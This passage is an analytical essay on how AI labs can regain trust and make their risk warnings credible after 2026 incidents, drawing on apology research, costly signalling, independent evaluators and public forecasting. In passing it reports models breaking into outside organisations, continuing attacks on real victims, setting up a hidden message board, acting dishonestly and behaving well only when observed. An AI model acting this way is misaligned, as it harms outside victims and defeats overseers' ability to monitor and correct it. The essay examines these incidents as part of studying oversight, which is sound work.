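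Eight weeks from the announcement ended in early November, but METR does not seem to have published its findings on the break-ins by early December. It did publish two other assessments of Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) covered how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, though METR was free to disclose that it had done so. The investigation of the break-ins may be late because it is thorough. Until METR publishes its findings, the explanation of September 9 rests on Anthropic's word and the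 one transcript it has made public.

### OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI could not be the first to disclose the break-in, because Hugging Face had announced it five days earlier. But Hugging Face had not said whose models were responsible, and OpenAI named itself, which probably explains much of the thanks it received for its candour. OpenAI then waited until August 5 to disclose that its staff had seen the models escape once before. Late additions like this damage trust because they suggest that the first confession was incomplete and make listeners wonder what else is missing.

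OpenAI arranged an outside investigation much faster than Anthropic did. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR worked at OpenAI for six days without payment and published its findings on August 26, 36 days after OpenAI's admission. Of the transcripts it examined, 7% were spoofed. Anthropic's staff also relied mainly on transcripts, and reported that Claude had never tried to hide evidence of its actions.

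The investigation was quick, but OpenAI had limited it to one week of a problem that had lasted for months. METR took no fee, but it depends on the labs for access to their models, and a lab that disliked its findings could decline to invite it back. This dependence weakens the findings as evidence of OpenAI's good faith, even if METR wrote exactly what it thought. METR had published its own account of the questions such investigations should answer and the access they need nearly a month before the OpenAI report, on the day after Anthropic began notifying its victims. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log all such incidents routinely and investigate the worst. A lab that did this would not have to decide during a scandal how much to let outsiders see.

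### Too late or too quiet

Anthropic was the first to tell the public about the false murder tip in Philadelphia, but the police still criticised the company for the delay. Anthropic did not know about the tip for 72 of the 83 days before the announcement, which was a failure of monitoring and so of ability. It then took nine days to tell the police, which was at least partly a choice, and people judge choices as matters of integrity or good will.

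Experiments on stealing thunder usually compare an organisation that discloses its own failure first with one that somebody else exposes. In Philadelphia, whether people were told at once or late mattered more. A victim who hears first from the company, but weeks after it could have known, has less reason to admire its honesty than a stranger reading the announcement.

Disclosing a failure also does little for trust if hardly anyone notices. On August 14, Anthropic published a long report on the risks from its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that the most serious item in the report was a gap in the filters meant to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon. The gap affected chats with contractors and lasted eleven months, until April 2026. Most coverage led with Anthropic's decision to raise its estimate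 of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic was technically the first to report its own bad news, so it can't fairly be accused of concealment. But people can't give it credit for a disclosure they haven't heard about, and a reader who later learns of the filters from an unfriendly headline may react as if Anthropic had hidden them. Issuing a press release for every failure would create the opposite problem, because critics would call it advertising. Publishing all incidents in one place on a fixed schedule would partly avoid both problems, because the company would no longer choose which ones to publicise. Anthropic said in September that it was setting up a regular process with clear criteria for what it reports and when.

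### Failures that keep coming

The accountant faced one accusation, as do most of the imaginary offenders in this research, but the labs have had several failures each. The reasoning that protects a person after one mistake gives less protection after three. In the invented example, an incompetent accountant was three times as likely as a competent one to make a mistake. Three independent mistakes are therefore 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as likely from an incompetent accountant, which is close to the ratio of 30 for a single deliberate fraud. A manager who was undecided beforehand should now think it 96% likely that the accountant is incompetent. Anthropic's four break-ins should count for less than four independent failures, since the same contractor had built all the tests with the same fault.

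Repetition also undermines an apology, which works after a blunder because it promises that the blunder won't happen again. The break-ins, the actions in the AISI tests and the false tip all took place before Anthropic announced its first reforms on July 30, so none of them broke a promise made that day. But the public learned of them on July 30, August 4, September 9 and October 9. Someone who followed the headlines but didn't check when the incidents took place would reasonably conclude that Anthropic had promised to improve and then failed three more times. A slower, more complete announcement in August might have done less damage, but it would have left the victims' customers uninformed for longer.

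The accountant was also a stranger to the students. Kim and colleagues expected their findings to hold in longer relationships. However, they cite an experiment by Bottom and others in which admitting fault restored cooperation better after a short acquaintance, while denying it worked better after a long one. People who have used ChatGPT or Claude daily for years may respond differently from people who know the companies only from the news.

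### Repairing the company or the warning

Kim and colleagues measured whether students would hire the accountant, and research on organisations measures customers' loyalty or their opinion of the firm. These experiments don't test whether people who hear an apology are more likely to believe the apologiser's next warning. That would hardly matter for most companies, but a safety-focused lab wants both to keep its customers and to have its warnings believed, and an explanation that helps with one can make the other harder.

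Anthropic's July explanation was good for the company because, if a wrong setting caused the break-ins, engineers can correct it, and the break-ins are weak evidence of how dangerous the models are. The September explanation was worse for the company but much better evidence for its warnings, since it reported that a model had kept attacking despite strong signs that its victims were real. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that by October Anthropic was describing the same model's behaviour in the British tests as severe overreach and dishonesty. A reader who accepts that account should trust Anthropic's control of its models less than in July and worry more about the models.

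Stealing thunder could create the same conflict. It helps an organisation partly by making the crisis seem less severe, but a lab that discloses a break-in as a warning about AI does not want it to seem minor. No experiment has tested whether early disclosure restores trust in a lab while making people less worried about the danger it disclosed. Researchers could test this by adding two groups to the experiment on warnings and failures. One group would read the lab's own announcement of a break-in, the other would read a newspaper's exposure of it, and both would then be asked how likely a disaster is.

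## How can a later warning be believed by people who do not trust the lab?

Some people will not forgive a lab however well it apologises. Amodei acknowledged this distrust in August 2026, when he said people worry that companies or governments are "cooking up some new way to screw them over" (Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). People with this worry can still believe a particular warning if the reasons for believing it don't depend on the lab's honesty.

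### The criminal who wanted tougher courts

In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams published a test of whether a disreputable person can be persuasive. Participants read an interview with either a convicted criminal or a respected public official, who argued that the courts should have either more power or less. The criminal was unpersuasive when he argued for weaker courts, which would have suited him, but about as persuasive as the official when he argued for stronger ones.

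Listeners discount a claim if they think the speaker would make it whether or not it was true. A criminal has no selfish reason to ask for harsher courts, so his bad character matters much less when he does.

People disagree about whether warnings hurt an AI lab or advertise its product, whereas a criminal's interests in court are clear. The 26% of Americans who said in a Politico poll that such warnings are marketing would therefore give a lab no credit for them.

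A lab can overcome this distrust only with statements that would embarrass it whether its warnings are sincere or just advertising. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, made one in September. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, which a cynic could dismiss as advertising. But it is hard to see how advertising would explain his admission that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)).

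Anthropic has acknowledged existential risks in its prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling them shares, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* (2026). Although such a warning could put investors off, it is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks. Investors can sue over a serious risk that a company left out, and have little reason to sue over one it included, so lawyers tend to list every danger they can think of. The passage might well be there even if nobody at Anthropic was worried.

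Speakers who know about this effect can exploit it by admitting something small so that people believe them about something large. The 1966 experiment also concerned opinions about courts, not AI risk. A forecaster who speaks against his own interest is probably sincere, but he can still be wrong.

### What did Jacob Coxon give up?

Economists have a stricter version of this idea. In 1973 Michael Spence showed that a qualification could raise a worker's pay even if the course taught nothing useful. In his example, productive workers are worth 2 to an employer and unproductive workers are worth 1, but the employer can't tell them apart. A course of length y costs an unproductive worker y and a productive worker only y/2, because she finds studying easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has finished the course and 1 to everyone else, so finishing it is worth an extra 1:

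an unproductive worker stays away if y > 1

a productive worker enrols if y/2 < 1, which means y < 2

Any course length between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two kinds of worker. If the course cost both the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. A costly signal works only if it costs more for someone who is bluffing.

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was not a marketing stunt. Anyone could say that, but he also gave up shares by leaving. He told Mills that he had left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested.

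This sacrifice comes close to meeting Spence's condition. Somebody who expects a disaster by 2030 has less use for shares than somebody who expects to retire on them, so leaving was a smaller sacrifice for a believer than it would have been for a bluffer. However, Coxon still has shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Those would probably lose value if governments halted AI development, and might gain value if talk of danger works as advertising, so both his admirers and his critics can reconcile them with their view of him.

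The sacrifice is good evidence that Coxon meant what he wrote, but people have given up fortunes for mistaken beliefs. How much his warning should change anyone's mind about the danger depends on what he had seen at two leading labs and how well he judged it. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, which a critic with a grudge would probably not have volunteered. He worried that pressure to race would make it cut corners later, so his warning was a prediction rather than a report of misconduct.

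Several people who stayed at Anthropic supported him, including Hubinger and another safety researcher, Joe Benton, who called his account "broadly accurate". They gave up less than he did, but they had the same access to evidence and were publicly agreeing with someone who had just accused their employer of gambling with people's lives.

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with earlier departures. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about one million in two days. The forfeited shares can't explain much of the difference, because Coxon's post already had 115 million views when Mills reported on the shares.

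Lichtenberg thought the main reason was timing, since public opinion had turned against data centres in the spring. He also described what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, regardless of the evidence. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, so readers can't judge from the number of views whether Coxon was right. Seeing his post many times still gives them only one former employee's account.

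A warning can reach many people and still not be useful. Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon had left the public anxious without saying what anyone should do.

### Asking everyone to slow down

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Altman agreed the same day. The comparison in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) helps in judging what either of them gave up by doing so.

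Suppose a lab gets 4 if it races while its rival slows down, 3 if both slow down, 2 if both race, and 1 if it slows down alone. Each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer 3. An executive who calls for a joint slowdown is asking to move from 2 to 3. He would want that if he feared a catastrophe, but also if he only wanted to spend less on the race or keep his company's lead, so the call is weak evidence that he fears a catastrophe. Slowing down alone would be strong evidence, because it would move his lab from 2 to 1.

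Still, it is unfair to call labs insincere just because they won't slow down alone. Anthropic was founded on the argument that careless rivals would build the technology anyway, and someone who believes that will keep building however frightened they are. Coxon told Time magazine that colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and tried to do their own part of it safely.

Earlier calls to slow down also required little sacrifice from the people making them. In June, Anthropic proposed a pause that all the leading labs would have to join. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, didn't think it was "a genuine call to slow down" and saw "zero chance" that rivals would agree (Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help build the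 tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, so other employees could sign with little fear of displeasing their bosses.

Some parts of the September proposal would restrict Anthropic more than other parts would. Berkowitz reported that Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, wanted a law that would let the government block unsafe models, which could include Anthropic's. She also wanted to stop sales of the most advanced chips to China, which would hold back Anthropic's competitors. A distrustful listener can reasonably give more weight to the first request. Anthropic also promised evaluators access without waiting for anyone else.

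OpenAI risked more by delaying its Astra model in August than it would have by signing a statement, because a delay gives rivals time to win customers. In late September the company also scrapped a version called Astra 6.1. The newsletter Transformer approved of the decision, but argued in a headline that OpenAI "shouldn't be the one to make" such decisions. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company dropped a model because it was dangerous or disappointing.

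In an appeal published by Transformer on October 8, Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, asked lab employees who put safety first to leave. He was asking his readers to make a sacrifice that could benefit LawZero, the non-profit he runs to try to build safer AI, which he wrote lacked "time, and people like you". But he also admitted that he had played down his colleagues' concerns for years and had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. Like the criminal's case for tougher courts, this admission damages the speaker.

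Employees who took his advice would send a signal much like Coxon's, but they would also leave the only places where anyone can see the most advanced models before release. If most of the worried employees left at once, the public would get many credible warnings together, and afterward fewer people would be able to give the next one. Bengio acknowledged that insiders have far more information than the public, but judged that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough.

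### Letting outsiders look

A lab can also ask people who don't share its interests to check its warning. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic said that some of its evidence would help attackers or competitors, so it would show the evidence to evaluators and let them publish their conclusions.

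This kind of access matters because serious failures can happen long before a model is released. Outside testers used to get a model only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo benefits from this conclusion because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but the dates support the argument. OpenAI's models set up their hidden message board in May, during the company's own tests.

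For evaluators, permission to publish matters as much as access to evidence. Despite Anthropic's redactions, METR listed in its November assessment which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust. They also know that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the officials regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR discloses that some of its employees have close friends at the labs. These employees also share a building with lab staff. An accountant with similar ties to a company would probably have to decline to audit it.

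These are good objections to relying on METR to restrain Anthropic, but they matter less when METR reports bad news, because dependence on the lab mostly makes an evaluator's reassurances less reliable. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a lenient evaluator, one inclined to favour the lab, reports a problem 50% of the time when there is one and 5% of the time when there isn't. For a strict evaluator, the figures are 90% and 10%. The lenient evaluator is then 10 times as likely to report a problem when there is one as when there isn't, and the strict evaluator is 9 times as likely, so a reader should take their reports about equally seriously. But a reader who initially put the chance of a problem at 50% should still put it at 34% after an all-clear from the lenient evaluator, compared with 10% after one from the strict evaluator.

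Outside evaluation works only if the lab would prefer the evaluator to find nothing. People who think danger is good marketing would expect a friendly evaluator to exaggerate what the models can do. They might be more convinced by an evaluator with a reason to embarrass the lab. Anthropic says it is in early discussions with Hugging Face, which suffered one of the attacks and competes for influence with the closed labs. If METR and Hugging Face reached the same conclusion, a cynic would have trouble attributing it to either one's motives.

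Evaluators can also fail. AISI's hacking tests harmed outsiders' interests when models acted on the open internet, and Irregular's faulty tests let models out at two companies. Coxon told Mills it is now "just a daily fact" that models know they are being tested. A model that behaves well only when observed could mislead an honest evaluator with full access.

Voluntary access also tends to shrink. Mowshowitz noticed that when OpenAI signed up its four assessors in November, it described this as meeting an agreement with the White House and did not mention Altman's broader September pledge. The same month, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, they include compulsory testing and auditing, and evaluators with employee-like access. A legal requirement would answer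 Gyges's point that the lab can end the arrangement when it likes, and 86% of Americans support compulsory independent standards.

### Evidence nobody has to be invited to see

Outsiders can check a lab's warning without an invitation if they can repeat the test themselves. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter, not just access. If a lab publishes the test on which its model behaved dangerously, a university can run it on any publicly available model. Anyone who gets a different result can report it. But a detailed test of hacking or weapons skills is also useful to hackers and weapon makers.

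A lab can reduce that problem by making it possible to check later what it knew at the time. It writes down, for example, the software flaws its model has found and uses a standard formula to turn the document into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing even a comma in the document would change the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the document from the hash. The lab publishes the hash now and the document once the flaws are fixed, and anyone can then confirm that the lab knew about the flaws when it said it did. But a lab could publish hashes of ten contradictory forecasts and later reveal only the forecast that came true. To prevent that, it would have to put every hash on one public list and eventually publish all the documents.

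Promises can be provable in a similar way if outsiders can establish whether the lab kept them. OpenAI's promise to halt work on any model that poses a "critical" risk does not meet this standard, because the company did not answer when asked whether it had such a model. The Singapore Consensus, an agenda for AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), calls for clear red lines on models' ability and tendency to undermine human control, and for secure access for independent third parties. With both, an evaluator could say whether a model had crossed a red line and whether the company had stopped work on it.

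They also want shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI. Compulsory reports would be easier to believe because the lab doesn't choose to make them. A voluntary disclosure might be candour or advertising, but a report that the law requires from every company, in the same format, is hard to mistake for advertising. Nichols (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists asked in October for AI breaches to be made public.

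The Singapore Consensus has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, so support for incident reporting goes well beyond the labs' critics. But it is a research agenda and does not require anyone to report incidents. Its contributors concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that companies need stronger incentives to use them.

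Even a strict law covers only the incidents that somebody notices. OpenAI learned of its models' attack from the victim, and Anthropic took months to find its own cases. A reporting system would therefore need accounts from both victims and labs, so that officials could compare them.

### Which warnings move people

Labs also have to decide what to warn about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues looked for the messages most likely to make people sign a petition or contact a politician. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

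Each message appeared about 3,500 times in the survey (1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18). A message scored zero if people picked it as best and worst equally often. Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about extinction came last. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest it did poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to a disaster unlike any they have experienced.

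People had to rank the messages, so the theme in last place could still be persuasive. Trippenbach and colleagues did not ask whether a message made anyone think the danger was more likely, compare speakers, or check whether anyone later signed or wrote anything. They finished before the incidents of 2026. Eleven months later, the most widely read warning about AI that year was about extinction.

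If a lab believes the gravest danger is losing control of its models, but talks about jobs instead because that message did better in the test, it is doing the marketing its critics accuse it of. It can still learn from the test that concrete harms hold people's attention. Concrete harms are also easier for readers to check.

### Rewriting a warning

People may distrust even a well-worded warning if it comes out alongside product news. In June, when Anthropic proposed a coordinated pause, it also disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. That figure is relevant to a warning about AI that builds its own successors, but it also advertises Claude. Anthropic's April warning about Mythos also introduced a new model. A lab must tell customers about a product's dangers when it sells the product, but it could publish its forecasts for the whole field on fixed dates.

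A warning is also more credible if it includes the lab's own failures. Amodei's September essay links to Anthropic's account of its own lapses, but the incident Berkowitz picked out from it was OpenAI's. A reader who hears only about a rival's accident may suspect a competitive motive.

Here is a vague warning of a familiar kind from an imaginary lab: "Increasingly powerful AI could soon pose catastrophic risks to the systems society depends on. We take these risks extremely seriously." The lab could have written this instead (every detail is invented):

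> We think there is a 15% chance that, before July 1, 2027, AI agents acting without a person's instruction will break into at least 100 organisations in one week. The agents could be ours or another developer's. A panel that we neither choose nor pay will decide whether this has happened, using reports from the victims. In 2026 our models broke into two organisations during tests, and we did not notice for three months. In a safe copy of that test, our newest model attacked simulated outsiders in 12 of 50 runs. Two universities have the test and will publish their results in March. We will update this estimate on the first day of every quarter.

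| Part of the warning | What a distrustful reader might suspect | How she can check |
|---|---|---|
| 15% before July 1, 2027 | The lab will claim it was right whatever happens | Wait for the date |
| 100 organisations in one week | The lab will redefine the disaster afterwards | Count the victims' reports |
| Independent panel | The lab will judge its own forecast | Find out who appoints and pays the panel |
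| Two break-ins, three months unnoticed | The lab is hiding its failures | Compare the victims' accounts |
| 12 of 50 runs | The lab staged the test for effect | Read the universities' results |
| Quarterly updates | The lab timed the warning to help a product | Compare the dates with its launches |

The new version makes a worse headline. Some readers will find 15% reassuring, and journalists may shorten it to "AI could hack 100 companies". The lab could also pick an event that suits it, which is a reason for outsiders to choose the questions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes something close to this, with evaluators verifying or falsifying a developer's safety claims and publicly reporting the result.

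One forecast of 15% hardly tests the lab, because a quiet year is likely either way. A series of forecasts about smaller events can test it, as daily probability forecasts do for weather forecasters. Suppose the lab publishes 20 forecasts over two years and gives each event a 30% chance, while a sceptic gives each 10%. If k of the 20 events happen, the likelihood ratio in favour of the lab is

(0.3 / 0.1)^k × (0.7 / 0.9)^(20 − k)

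With six events, the likelihood ratio is about 22, so a reader who began undecided between the lab and the sceptic should be about 96% confident in the lab's figure. With two events, the ratio is about 0.1, and she should be about 9% confident. She can work this out without trusting anyone at the company. However, the calculation treats the events as independent, and one bad summer could produce several of them. A lab with a good record of forecasting break-ins might also be a poor judge of extinction risk, which has no smaller cases to practise on.
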